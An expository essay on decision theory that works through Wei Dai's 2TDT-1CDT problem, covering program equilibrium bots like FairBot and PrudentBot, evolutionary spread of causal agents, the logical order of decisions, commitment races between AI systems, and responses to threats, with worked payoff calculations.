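Yudkowsky suggested that timeless agents in a large population could limit the number of defectors by each setting a "minimum cooperator frequency threshold" and starting to defect if the share of cooperators fell below it. A threshold much higher than one in five, the share at which cooperating stops being worthwhile, could deter any sizeable group from turning causal, because the group would end the cooperation it hoped to exploit.

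But the threshold can't be too strict. Suppose 10% of the population are natives who will defect whatever happens. Timeless agents who tolerate them get 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on average. If they had promised to defect unless 95% cooperated, they would all get 1. They need a threshold just low enough to allow for the natives but high enough that converts would trigger defection. Yudkowsky said he was highly unsure whether any of this would work, since it again depended on who goes first.

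Omega's agents would prefer to punish converts and leave natives alone, rather than tolerate or punish every causal program. If this deterred every timeless entrant from converting, they would get 5 − 2.5p, which is better than 5 − 4p whenever there are any natives and better than 2.5 whenever there are any timeless entrants. The threat would no longer depend on the share of natives, because natives would never be punished.

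In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”*, a recent paper on bargaining between AI systems, each agent's bargaining procedure takes information about the other's as an input. Agents can therefore make conditional commitments and don't have to choose between making a rigid demand and conceding to whoever commits first. They may also open or close information channels before they bargain.

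Omega's agents can't base punishment on an entrant's history because the rewrite hides it. Converts want their history to stay hidden, but natives have good reason to reveal theirs. If a native could prove that it had always been causal, perhaps with a dated copy of its original code, it would be safe from punishment and would get 6. Other natives would then want to offer the same proof, and soon a causal program without one would almost certainly be a convert. Omega's agents could punish it with very little risk of punishing a native, so Dai's large majority of natives would no longer protect a timeless entrant that turned itself causal.

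## How much depends on not knowing the opponent

The entrant benefits from hiding its history, but it depends even more on Omega's agents not knowing, when they move, whether they are facing the entrant or each other. If they could tell, a causal entrant would lose.

Suppose Omega tells each agent who its opponent is just before it moves. When the two agents meet, they cooperate as before and get 5 each. An agent that meets a causal entrant knows that its opponent will play D, so it defects too, and the entrant gets 1. An entrant that stays timeless gets 5, as long as its choice is linked to theirs. Omega's agents gain from knowing, too. With a causal entrant in the game, each now averages

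½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3

instead of 2.5.

Nobody has to make a threat in this version. Once an agent recognises a defector, defecting is its best move whatever policy it had before, so the entrant's vow to convert regardless has no effect. The two sides argue over credibility in Dai's game only because Omega's agents can't punish the entrant without giving up their cooperation with each other.

The agents could also manage with less than certainty. Suppose each gets a hint about its opponent that is wrong with probability x, independently of the other's hint, and plays D whenever the hint points to the entrant. When the two agents meet, each defects by mistake with probability x, and they average 5 − 4x, just like the players who rolled dice to escape a large group. Against the entrant, an agent gets 1 if the hint is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its overall average is

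½(5 − 4x) + ½(1 − x) = 3 − 2.5x

This is more than 2.5 when x is below one-fifth, so the agents should ignore any hint that is right less than 80% of the time. Once the hints are just good enough to use, a causal entrant's payoff drops from 6 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, and it would have done much better by staying timeless.

### Programs that read each other's code

In one model from game theory, the players always know whom they face. Two people each submit a computer program, and each program receives the other's source code before it picks a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither person could gain by submitting a different one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1980s. Binmore considered players who exchange code before a game, although he thought cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma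 was irrational. Howard and McAfee each found a program that can cooperate safely, and Tennenholtz later rediscovered it.

Their program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If you know that I have submitted CliqueBot, then with Dai's payoffs you get 5 for submitting an exact copy and at most 1 for submitting anything else. You should submit the copy even if you follow CDT, because the code you submit physically causes my program to cooperate.

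CliqueBot is very fragile. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, who devised the case of the two $1 boxes with Conitzer, explained why to Filan in a February 2026 interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. If one person's program contains an extra space, the two programs defect against each other. They also defect if one person writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". People who write their programs separately would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

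A more flexible program might run the opponent's code to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof instead. FairBot cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. (Logicians know how to translate statements about programs into statements about numbers.)

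It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, which holds for any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second one does. The proof then goes as follows:

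1. By the second program's code, if A is provable, then B is true. By the first program's code, if B is provable, then A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. Arithmetic can prove step 2 from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".

Both searches succeed, and the programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this. The result holds even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages, because the proof depends on what the programs do and not on their text.

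FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 6. Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. A program that always cooperates fails this second test. The four kinds of opponent get the following responses:

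| | Its exact copy | The same program, differently written | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **FairBot** | C | C | C | D |
| **PrudentBot** | C | C | D | D |

All three programs defect against an unconditional defector. CliqueBot does so because the defector's code differs from its own, and the other two because they can't find a proof that the defector will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and all three qualify. A causal entrant known to be playing against any of them would get 1.

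Omega's agents can also read code, but they don't know whether the code they have read belongs to their opponent, so reading code better wouldn't help them. To be unexploitable in Dai's game, they would have to defect every time, and they would get 1 instead of 2.5. They accept a loss against the entrant because that is the only way they can cooperate with each other.

The theory of program equilibrium is also less settled than the table might suggest. Barasz and colleagues hoped to identify a best program of this kind, but found several obstacles to defining one. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that researchers generally prefer programs that respond to what the opponent does rather than to how its author wrote it. He and his colleagues have studied programs that simulate each other. But "robust" is still an intuitive notion with no agreed formal definition, which a game theorist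 at their conference poster found strange. It's unclear, for instance, how harshly a program should treat an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time. So the theory shows that some programs can recognise each other and cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that any two sensible timeless agents would.

Recognition can also fail when it relies on superficial signs. Oesterheld recalled a programming tournament from around 2014 in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words. He thought the winning program contained those words and defected anyway. Dai's entrant wants Omega's agents to take it for a native causal agent, but if opponents knew whom they were facing, a defector would need to pass for a timeless one.

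Players may be able to choose whether to show their code. In Oesterheld's example, a charity could publish the program that decides where its money goes, or keep it secret and give up any cooperation that depends on others reading it. A timeless player surrounded by similar players has good reason to publish, while a causal player would prefer that nobody did. If most timeless players published, the ones who kept their code secret would be mostly causal, and others would start defecting against them.

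### A population of strangers

Causal agents do well when nobody can show their code. Cousin_it described a population like this in his story of Alice and Bob, where Bob is a mutant who runs CDT, and asked what would keep the number of Bobs small. No one calculates an answer in the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, but Dai's payoffs are enough for a rough calculation.

Let r be the chance that a randomly chosen opponent is timeless. As in the three-player game, timeless agents average 5r by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so they cooperate while r is above one-fifth. A causal agent then gets 6 from each timeless opponent and 1 from each causal one, for an average of

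6r + (1 − r) = 5r + 1

So causal agents always get exactly 1 more than timeless agents, for as long as the timeless agents cooperate.

Suppose that each agent leaves offspring of its own type in proportion to its payoff, and that one agent in a hundred starts out causal. The causal share grows by about a fifth per generation at first, and more slowly as causal agents become common. It reaches almost half after 22 generations and passes four-fifths after 26. At that point the timeless agents start defecting against everybody, so everyone gets 1. Neither type has an advantage any more, so some timeless agents survive.

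To answer cousin_it's question, nothing in the game itself limits the Bobs' spread until they are a large majority. Once fewer than 80% of the population are timeless, even the causal agents get less than the 5 that everyone got before the first mutation. But any causal agent that became timeless would lose another point.

If the agents could recognise each other, evolution would favour the timeless ones instead. Timeless agents would cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else, averaging 5r + (1 − r) = 4r + 1, while causal agents would always get 1.

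| Share of timeless agents | Timeless, among strangers | Causal, among strangers | Timeless, if recognised | Causal, if recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 2.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |

When agents can tell what kind of agent the others are, the timeless ones do better, however rare they are. Whether the same mutation spreads or dies out depends on whether Bob's neighbours can tell what kind of agent he is.

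An imperfect test is less useful here than it was in the three-player game, because false alarms are costly when nearly everyone is timeless. If the test is wrong with probability x, defecting on its advice beats always cooperating only when

x < (1 − r) ÷ (1 + 3r)

When half the population is causal, the test has to be right more than 80% of the time, as before. That threshold rises to about 97% when one agent in ten is causal, and to about 99.75% when one in a hundred is. So the first few Bobs are safe even from quite a good test, because their neighbours lose less by putting up with them than by wrongly defecting against each other.

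A much worse test could still stop the Bobs from spreading, if timeless agents were willing to pay for it. With one agent in ten causal and a test that is right 60% of the time, timeless agents who followed the test would average 3.12 and causal agents 2.8. The timeless agents would then have more offspring, but they could have had 4.5 each by ignoring the test. An agent that wants only paperclips would take the 4.5, even if this meant that in the long run there were fewer agents like it. (If its descendants would also make paperclips, it might think again.)

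### Requiring more cooperators

Timeless agents could try to contain defectors without recognising them by adopting Yudkowsky's "minimum cooperator frequency threshold", under which they would all defect if too small a share of the population cooperated.

Whether this works depends on how the potential defectors decide. Suppose cooperation ends when the share of cooperators falls below 90%. A large group of timeless agents stays timeless, because its members decide alike and would push the share below 90% if they converted. Causal agents like Bob, who never decided to become causal, consider only what their own defection will cause. One defector makes almost no difference to the share, so each takes the extra point until cooperation ends.

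The threshold therefore deters timeless agents from converting but does nothing about mutants. If causal agents start at 1% of the population and multiply as before, they pass 10% after 13 generations. Cooperation then ends 13 generations sooner than it would have without the threshold. The Bobs stop spreading, but everyone now gets 1, whereas timeless agents could still have got about 4.5 each if they had kept cooperating.

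A high threshold makes more sense if something outside the game favours timeless agents, for example if they sometimes also meet Newcomb's problem and win the million. Suppose this advantage is worth less than a point per game, too little to stop the Bobs by itself. While everyone is defecting, the timeless share slowly recovers. When it rises above 90%, the timeless agents cooperate again and the Bobs start to gain on them. The share then hovers around 90%, and a timeless agent averages about 4.5 points per game during each spell of cooperation. Without the higher threshold, the share would hover around one-fifth, where cooperating scores hardly any better than defecting.

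### 2TDT-1CDT

Dai's problem was still under discussion in November 2010, under the name 2TDT-1CDT. When a commenter asked which problems in decision theory were still open, cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, listed 2TDT-1CDT first of five. Nesov asked why it was not already resolved, and pointed to earlier comments by himself and Yudkowsky. Cousin_it answered that, as far as he remembered, Dai hadn't considered it completely solved that summer.

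Dai replied to Nesov 13 years later. He thought the problem was definitely still open and restated it in evolutionary form. One member of a group of timeless or updateless agents has mutated into a causal agent, and everybody knows this but not which member it is. The mutant does better than the others, and Dai said it would want to be very careful not to become timeless, hand its decisions to a timeless AI, or accidentally become correlated with the rest of the group. He found this outcome weird but didn't think it necessarily showed that the timeless theories were wrong. He also asked how we know that we aren't in the mutant's position.

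Yudkowsky had considered something similar in the 2009 thread. He suspected that most civilisations that manage to build an AI with their own values would know, when deciding whether it should run TDT, that other civilisations faced the same choice. They would then belong to a large correlated group and couldn't safely defect. But he sometimes suspected that most AIs in the universe are paperclip maximisers created by accident in experiments. If nobody could tell these from careful designers' AIs, the designers would be a small hidden group and might be able to exploit this. He said there was no way he would try that in real life. Whether we are like Bob therefore depends partly on how many others reason as we do and whether they can identify us, and we have very little evidence about either.

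Dai raised the problem again in 2023, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, this time for a population with a few unidentified causal agents. One reader replied that it wasn't a serious problem for timeless or updateless theories, because it is always an advantage if others think they are correlated with you and you know they aren't. The reader compared this to knowing that you can get away with cheating when everyone else thinks they can't.

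This is a good account of why the causal agents win, although nobody in Dai's population has to be mistaken. The timeless agents know that some of their opponents are causal and cooperate anyway because the odds are good. More importantly, the reply gives a causal agent no reason to change. Dai's puzzle was that if a causal agent has good reason not to become more like an updateless one, it's hard to say why updateless theory is a clear advance.

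Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents called infra-Bayesianism, proposed an answer in the same discussion. Her agents "haggle" by first demanding the highest payoff they could each get in the game and then gradually lowering their demands. As soon as some group of agents can guarantee payoffs that satisfy all its members, the group fixes its strategy, and the remaining agents keep lowering their demands.

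In Dai's three-player game, three identical hagglers all cooperate. If two lower their demands at the same pace and the third lowers its demands much more slowly, the two may settle on cooperating while the third defects. If all three have very different paces, they may all defect. A causal agent could therefore keep its payoff of 6 by becoming a slow haggler. Kosoy thought that at least one kind of haggler would do no worse than a causal agent in this game. In an ordinary two-player prisoner's dilemma, she expected a causal agent to prefer becoming a haggler, because hagglers that are similar enough can cooperate.

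This addresses Dai's puzzle more directly than the comparison with cheating, because it describes something a causal agent might want to become. It resembles Yudkowsky's LDT-Prime, which also keeps the benefits of a timeless theory while choosing differently from the others. But Kosoy's theory doesn't identify one best haggler, because how fast an agent lowers its demands depends partly on its prior, and different priors do better in different situations.

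Kosoy argued that every theory must have this limitation. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. If an ideal theory gave a single answer for every game, two drivers who both followed it would have to do equally well against each other, so neither could count on going straight while the other swerved. Any sane driver would swerve to avoid a rock, so a rock does better than a driver who follows the ideal theory. Dai didn't think this was the same puzzle, because a rock has no decision theory. He found Kosoy's account of his own game plausible if the mathematics worked out, but said he would be dissatisfied if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy answered that the prior is clearly subjective.

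The work was unpublished at the time, and Kosoy withdrew some of her first claims during the exchange. She also considered what happens if all the players can choose how to haggle. A slow haggler does well against a fast one, so each player would like to be the slow one. Kosoy expected the result to be much like a game of chicken.

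## Who decides first when each player predicts the other

A driver in a game of chicken wants to settle on going straight before the other driver decides. Both sides in Dai's game want a similar advantage. The entrant wants Omega's agents to treat its conversion as a fixed fact, and the agents want the entrant to treat their policy of punishing causal programs the same way.

Timing seems to favour the entrant, since it rewrites itself before the agents read its code. Game theorists usually solve such games by *backward induction*, working back from the last move as Selten did from the twentieth town. In Dai's game, this reasoning leads the entrant to convert.

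Backward induction assumes that an earlier move is already settled when someone chooses how to respond to it. But the entrant decides whether to convert by predicting the response, so a later decision helps determine an earlier one. After Yudkowsky asked who acts first when timeless agents negotiate, Dai said he had failed to realise that such agents can't use backward induction on the physical order of decisions, and that "we need some notion of the logical order of decisions".

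Each side uses its threat to try to come first in this logical order, so that the other side takes the threat as given and responds to it. The entrant stays timeless if the agents' policy comes first, but if the entrant's vow comes first, the agents tolerate its conversion to a causal decision theorist. Both outcomes are consistent with everyone predicting everyone else correctly, so accurate prediction doesn't determine which one happens.

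### Who can simulate whom

Dai proposed that the logical order of decisions depends on which player can simulate the other. By his definition, A can simulate B if A has trustworthy information about B's source code and can work out what B will do, either by running the code or by analysing it with reliable shortcuts. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, B's decision comes first. A has to take B's decision as given, while B can treat A's decision as depending on its own.

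In chicken, this helps B. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Go straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If B goes straight, A works this out and swerves, because −1 is better than −10. If B swerves, A goes straight. B therefore gets 1 for going straight and −1 for swerving, so it goes straight and wins. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins in the same way. If neither driver could predict the other, there would be an equilibrium in which each swerves nine times in ten. They would crash once in a hundred games and average −0.1 each.

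Yudkowsky thought moving second always seemed to be a disadvantage, and asked for counterexamples. A commenter suggested war, where it helps to know the enemy's plans, and haggling over something of uncertain value, where each party may want the other to name a price first. Dai added rock-paper-scissors, where A wins every time if it can simulate B, for example by playing paper when it predicts rock. Going first helps in chicken because the opponent's best reply to "straight" is to swerve, which is what the first player wants, whereas in rock-paper-scissors the best reply to any move beats it.

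Yudkowsky wondered whether a player could still go first in rock-paper-scissors by adopting a conditional strategy, such as "rock if you play scissors". Dai asked him to imagine an opponent whose move depends on the first googolplex digits of pi, which only the opponent can compute. A player who can't work out the opponent's move can't carry out the conditional strategy, so who goes first again depends on who can simulate whom.

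Yudkowsky imagined a tournament between programs with equal computing power, in which each program reads its opponent's code and has 100 million steps to produce a move. Dai suggested a program that starts from a random number, repeatedly applies SHA-512, a standard scrambling function, until time has almost run out, and then turns the result into rock, paper or scissors. Unless someone finds a shortcut, an opponent would need nearly all its time just to discover the move.

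Dai's rule is harder to apply to his own game. Omega's agents can easily predict a CDT program, which suggests that the program goes first. But the entrant chose that program, and before the rewrite it knew how Omega's agents worked, while they knew nothing of its history. If we compare the agents with the original entrant instead, the entrant is the better simulator, so the agents go first and their threat should deter it. Dai thought that both sides seemed to move at the same time in the logical sense, in which case his rule doesn't determine who wins.

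### When less computing power helps

If simulation ability determines logical order, a driver in a game of chicken can win by being too weak to predict the other driver. Yudkowsky objected that a stronger agent can always use less of its computing power, and that one with more knowledge can always follow the strategy it would have used without it. He considered regret at having more of either a sure sign that an agent is reflectively inconsistent. He also argued that if both players want to go logically first, probably neither will, and that the solution won't involve a single fixed order of decisions.

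Dai replied that a timeless agent can't always gain by calculating less. Suppose two similar TDT agents play chicken, and one considers not working out the other's move. Their decisions may be correlated, so if the first agent stops calculating, the second may stop too. Then neither can predict the other or go first, and they average −0.1 instead of the 1 the first agent had hoped for.

An agent that lacks the computing power to predict its opponent avoids this problem, as long as the opponent knows it does. It didn't decide to be weak, so its weakness isn't correlated with any of its opponent's decisions. Agents that were causal from the start have the same advantage over timeless agents that try to imitate them.

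Yudkowsky thought computing power was a distraction. He said a TDT agent needs very little of it for a simple problem, because it doesn't have to follow "I simulate you simulating me" forever. When it reaches its own decision inside the simulation, it assumes an answer instead of calculating again. An agent too weak to do this can't use TDT at all. He therefore thought the contest was over the logical structure of the game, and found it odd to imagine agents competing to be stupider. His argument explains why two timeless agents needn't compete in that way, but an agent that doesn't run TDT may still win at chicken by being unable to respond.

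A powerful agent might also be able to go first without giving up any computing power. In a comment under *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (Chris_Leong, 2018), jessicata described an agent that is *logically* updateless, meaning it picks its policy without first updating on the results of its calculations. When it expects to benefit, such an agent commits to a policy early in "logical time", before it has done much thinking, so even a predictor with little computing power can know what it will do. The drawback is that the agent has to choose its policy when it understands very little about the game.

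### A prisoner's dilemma played in turn

Extra computing power can also destroy cooperation. In Dai's example, two agents that resemble TDT agents but are not perfectly correlated play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

Consider the second player before it knows anything about the first player's move, and let m be the probability that the two choices match. It expects 5m for cooperating and

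1 × m + 6 × (1 − m) = 6 − 5m

for defecting, so it cooperates if m is above 0.6. After it has seen the first player cooperate, an agent that updates in the ordinary way loses this correlation and defects. A UDT agent keeps it, so both players can get 5.

Now suppose the second player has enough computing power to simulate the first player perfectly. After the simulation, it knows the first player's move even if it hasn't seen it. It has no uncertainty, and Dai reasoned that without uncertainty there is no correlation, so the second player defects. The first player expects this and defects too, so each gets 1.

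Dai's version of UDT might not prevent this. One component, which he called the "mathematical intuition subroutine", estimates the logical consequences of each possible choice. If this component is built to be as accurate as possible, it will simulate the opponent whenever it can. A less thorough component might lead to a better outcome, but the agent optimises only its choices, not how the component works.

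Nesov objected that the first player's move might itself depend on the second player's. The simulation would then produce a rule, such as "cooperate if you would cooperate", rather than a definite move. Dai answered that the second player could keep simulating until the first player ran out of time and had to output something. Nesov thought exact simulation was crude, since one can often prove general facts about a program without running it. He also asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection. Dai said that it has no choice in his formulation. Dai also didn't want to forbid exact simulation altogether, because it is clearly the right approach in rock-paper-scissors. He added the problem to his "pile of unsolved problems".

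Another commenter asked how the weaker player could predict the stronger one well enough to defect. The weaker player only has to realise that the stronger one will finish its calculation and then defect whatever the answer, which doesn't require a full simulation. If the weaker player thinks the stronger one will return cooperation with probability r and otherwise defect, it expects 5r from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects when r is below one-fifth.

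A timeless entrant that has already seen its opponent's move is in the second player's position. If the correlation then disappears, the entrant will defect whether it has seen C or D, and Omega's agents can read this in its code. A first player in Dai's two-player example would defect, but each of Omega's agents may be facing the other agent instead of the entrant, so they cooperate, just as they do with a causal program. The entrant then gets 6 without rewriting itself, as Yudkowsky claimed it could.

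The result is different if Omega's agents punish timeless defectors. This entrant can't make itself cooperate when its turn comes, so it has to deal with the problem earlier, when it chooses its code. If the agents would spare causal defectors, it should become causal and take the 6, as Dai argued. If they would punish every defector, it should rewrite itself as a program that copies the move it sees. Omega's agents would then get 5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so they would cooperate, and the entrant would get 5 instead of 1. A UDT entrant could follow the copying policy without rewriting itself. So a timeless entrant that updates on its opponent's move may have a reason to change its theory, but it could move towards UDT as easily as towards CDT.

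### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo described a more general form of the contest to go first. He originally wrote that people had been thinking about the problem since at least 2016. Dai replied with a link to the 2009 thread, which he called "mostly highly confused, as you might expect", and Kokotajlo corrected the date.

Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other, so each wants to commit as early as possible.

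"First" here refers to each agent's subjective timeline, not clock time. Kokotajlo describes each agent as learning about the others along its own timeline and, at each point, giving way to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent can therefore lose the race to commit by thinking about its opponent for too long. The danger is that two agents may commit without knowing about each other's commitments, like drivers in a game of chicken who both throw out their steering wheels.

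The payoffs for chicken show why an agent might take this risk. Let c be the probability that the other driver has already committed to going straight, unseen. If it has, committing leads to a crash. If it hasn't, suppose that it will see your commitment and swerve. Committing is then worth

1 × (1 − c) − 10c = 1 − 11c

Let c be the chance that the other driver commits. If you wait and the other driver has committed, you will find out and swerve, for −1. If the other driver hasn't committed, you will play the ordinary game, for −0.1 on average. Waiting is worth −0.1 − 0.9c and committing is worth 1 − 11c, so committing is better when c is below about 11%. Two drivers who each put c at 5% will both commit, expecting 0.45, and both will get −10.

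Even agents that only want to protect themselves can end up in this situation. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies heavily, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other objects to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

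Suppose Alice and Bob must agree on one of three deals, or on a lottery between them, and get nothing if they disagree. The first deal gives Alice 0 and Bob 12, the second gives Alice 10 and Bob 7, and the third gives Alice 12 and Bob 0. The Nash solution is the second deal, which has the highest product of payoffs, 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 8, two-thirds of their maximum, through a lottery that picks the second deal 80% of the time and the first deal otherwise. If Alice follows Nash and Bob follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, she demands 10 and he demands 8, which no deal or lottery can provide. Each sees the other's demand as bullying and has already committed to punish it.

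Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who notice the danger have to weigh making better commitments against the advantage of committing before others learn about them. They would all benefit if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing sooner. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but he considered it important to find out.

A commenter pointed out that a commitment is useless if the opponent doesn't know about it. In chicken, wearing a blindfold counters a driver who throws out the steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to remove the wheel. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is rather like making a commitment, because you bind yourself to act on your initial beliefs and hope the other driver will notice and adapt. A blindfold also doesn't help much against an opponent whose move you can work out by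 thinking.

Omega's agents wouldn't benefit from refusing to read the entrant's code, even if they could. Suppose they refused and treated its move as independent of theirs. If it defects, they average 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If it cooperates, they average 5 by cooperating and 3.5 by defecting. They would cooperate either way, so the entrant could defect for 6 without worrying about their threat.

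When Dai linked to the old thread, he highlighted his own remark that a timeless agent's decision to use less computing power might be correlated with its opponents' decisions. Such a correlation might end the race to think as little as possible, because an agent wouldn't gain by thinking less if its opponents did the same. But somebody would have to judge how strong the correlation was before deciding how long an agent should think, which Dai called "a really hairy thing to have to do".

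### Why updatelessness doesn't end the race

Updateless agents may not avoid commitment races, even though they already act on the policy that looked best at the start. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once, so agents may also race to become updateless.

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updateless reasoning leaves agents with a basic trade-off between keeping the benefits of a policy chosen in advance and using what they learn later. He adapted the coin-toss problem by replacing the toss with whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. Before calculating the digit, an agent expects to gain from a policy of paying. If it calculates the digit and lets its choice depend on the answer, it may refuse to pay and lose that benefit. But mathematical knowledge is useful for many purposes, so an agent can't sensibly avoid all of it.

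In chicken, a driver could plan to watch the other and go straight only if the other swerves. This plan avoids crashes, but an opponent who knows about it can go straight and win. A driver who goes straight no matter what can't be exploited this way but may crash. UDT recommends whichever plan looks better under the agent's prior, and it doesn't require two agents to have compatible priors. The two drivers who each estimated a 5% risk were both following the best policy under their own priors. Updating on each other's commitments later wouldn't help, because they had committed not to respond.

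The same thing could happen in Dai's game if Omega's agents were updateless. They might start out confident that timeless entrants give in to threats, while the entrant starts out confident that opponents give in to vows. The entrant would then become a causal decision theorist, the agents would punish it, and everyone would get 1.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent can learn anything it likes and then react as its past self would have wanted, so information shouldn't harm it. Soto agreed, but said the trade-off is about whether to let the agent's action depend on the information. More dependence lets the agent respond better to some opponents but lets others exploit it. He saw no way to choose how much dependence to allow without relying on the agent's prior. An agent also can't learn everything and then decide which information to use, because that decision would depend on everything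 it had learned.

Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. Soto compared it with trying to beat a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve. More intelligent agents may find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a larger share. Soto thought it unlikely that most superintelligent systems would end up equally updateless and coordinate without falling into such races.

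One commenter suggested that agents should update on their own calculations but not on their observations. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and could still cooperate in many problems like Newcomb's. But this approach leads to mutual defection in Dai's sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second player calculates the first player's move. The commenter was willing to lose some value in rare cases. Soto also doubted that all agents would distinguish calculation from observation in the same way, or would give up the apparent benefits of ignoring the distinction.

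Another commenter thought that an updateless agent didn't need to commit early. When a threat arrives, it could ask what it would have committed to if it had considered the situation beforehand with its current intelligence. Kokotajlo replied that this hypothetical is hard to define. The agent's current intelligence includes what it has learned about how common such threats are and who makes them, so someone has to decide which knowledge to remove.

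### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Agents might do better with commitments that leave room for later learning. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that agents commit to agreeing on a model of the world when they meet and then applying a bargaining solution to it. They could keep learning in the meantime, but they would still need compatible ideas of which bargaining solutions are acceptable. For example, Alice and Bob could agree on every fact about their three deals and still demand 10 and 8.

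*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) studies players who choose reaction functions, which specify an action in response to the actions of others. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, could make a player's commitment to a reaction function credible. Reaction functions alone don't settle who goes first. In the game of chicken, if both drivers commit to copying each other, they could both swerve or both go straight and crash. If each commits to doing the opposite of the other, either driver could win. If one commits to copying and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both commitments.

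Some writers have proposed a shared system that puts commitments in order. Each commitment freezes at a set time and can depend only on commitments that freeze earlier. Anyone who learns the final decision before the freeze can cancel it, so a player gains little by revealing it early to frighten an opponent. The aim is to have only one race, at the beginning. But the players would need to share the system before they started making threats, and the entrant and Omega's agents have no chance to do this.

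Kokotajlo later suggested that agents could keep learning in general but postpone the dangerous part, thinking in detail about what exploitative opponents might do, until they had found a good way to bargain. He was fairly optimistic that capable agents would manage this, but he suspected that no simple algorithm of the kind decision theorists usually study would do well among many different agents.

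Dai was less confident. In a later exchange under the same post, he wrote that he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others seemed to be stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky thought that commitment races only occur between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent's early commitment, and he gave a rule for responding to such a commitment in a simple bargaining game. But he agreed with Dai that there was a basic structural problem, and he didn't know how to solve it.

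## Answering threats without rewarding them

Yudkowsky proposed avoiding these contests by responding only to offers that you want others to have a reason to make. In the 2009 thread he told Dai that "you don't want to respond to most logical threats", because responding gives opponents a reason to make them. If somebody arranges to destroy the universe unless you pay a ransom, you should already have decided to refuse and die with them, even if they have arranged to ignore your decision. You should also have decided in advance to accept an offer to trade silver for gold at a rate that benefits you both.

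In Dai's game, a causal program is in effect a demand that Omega's agents settle for 2.5. If the entrant knows that they would refuse, it has no reason to rewrite itself. But if the agents refuse every causal program, they lose a lot when most of those programs come from natives, and they lose more than they save when that share exceeds 5/8. They lose less by refusing only some of the time.

### Doing at least as well as a rock

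Yudkowsky later argued that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since it could always behave like one. He made an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular decision algorithms. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, a question posted on LessWrong, quotes his example. The players have a third move, Nuke, and if either plays it, both get −100. You could threaten a naive opponent with Nuke unless it plays C, and then play D yourself. But you would have no reason to threaten a rock that always plays D. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent shouldn't build into itself a capacity to give in to Nuke, but should still be able to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

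The person asking the question imagined a threatener who sometimes nukes a rock anyway, to convince its other victims that surrender is their best option. Against this opponent, behaving like a rock gets you −100.

Suppose the payoffs for C and D are Dai's, and a share v of the targets give in. The threatener gets 6 from each of these and −100 from each of the others. If it dropped the threat and simply defected against defectors, it would get 1 every time. Threatening is therefore worthwhile only if

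6v − 100(1 − v) > 1

which means v must be above about 95%. A few stubborn targets are enough to put this threatener out of business. Unfortunately each of them pays 100 for it, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

### Unfair offers

We can use the ultimatum game to work out how often an agent has to refuse. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing.

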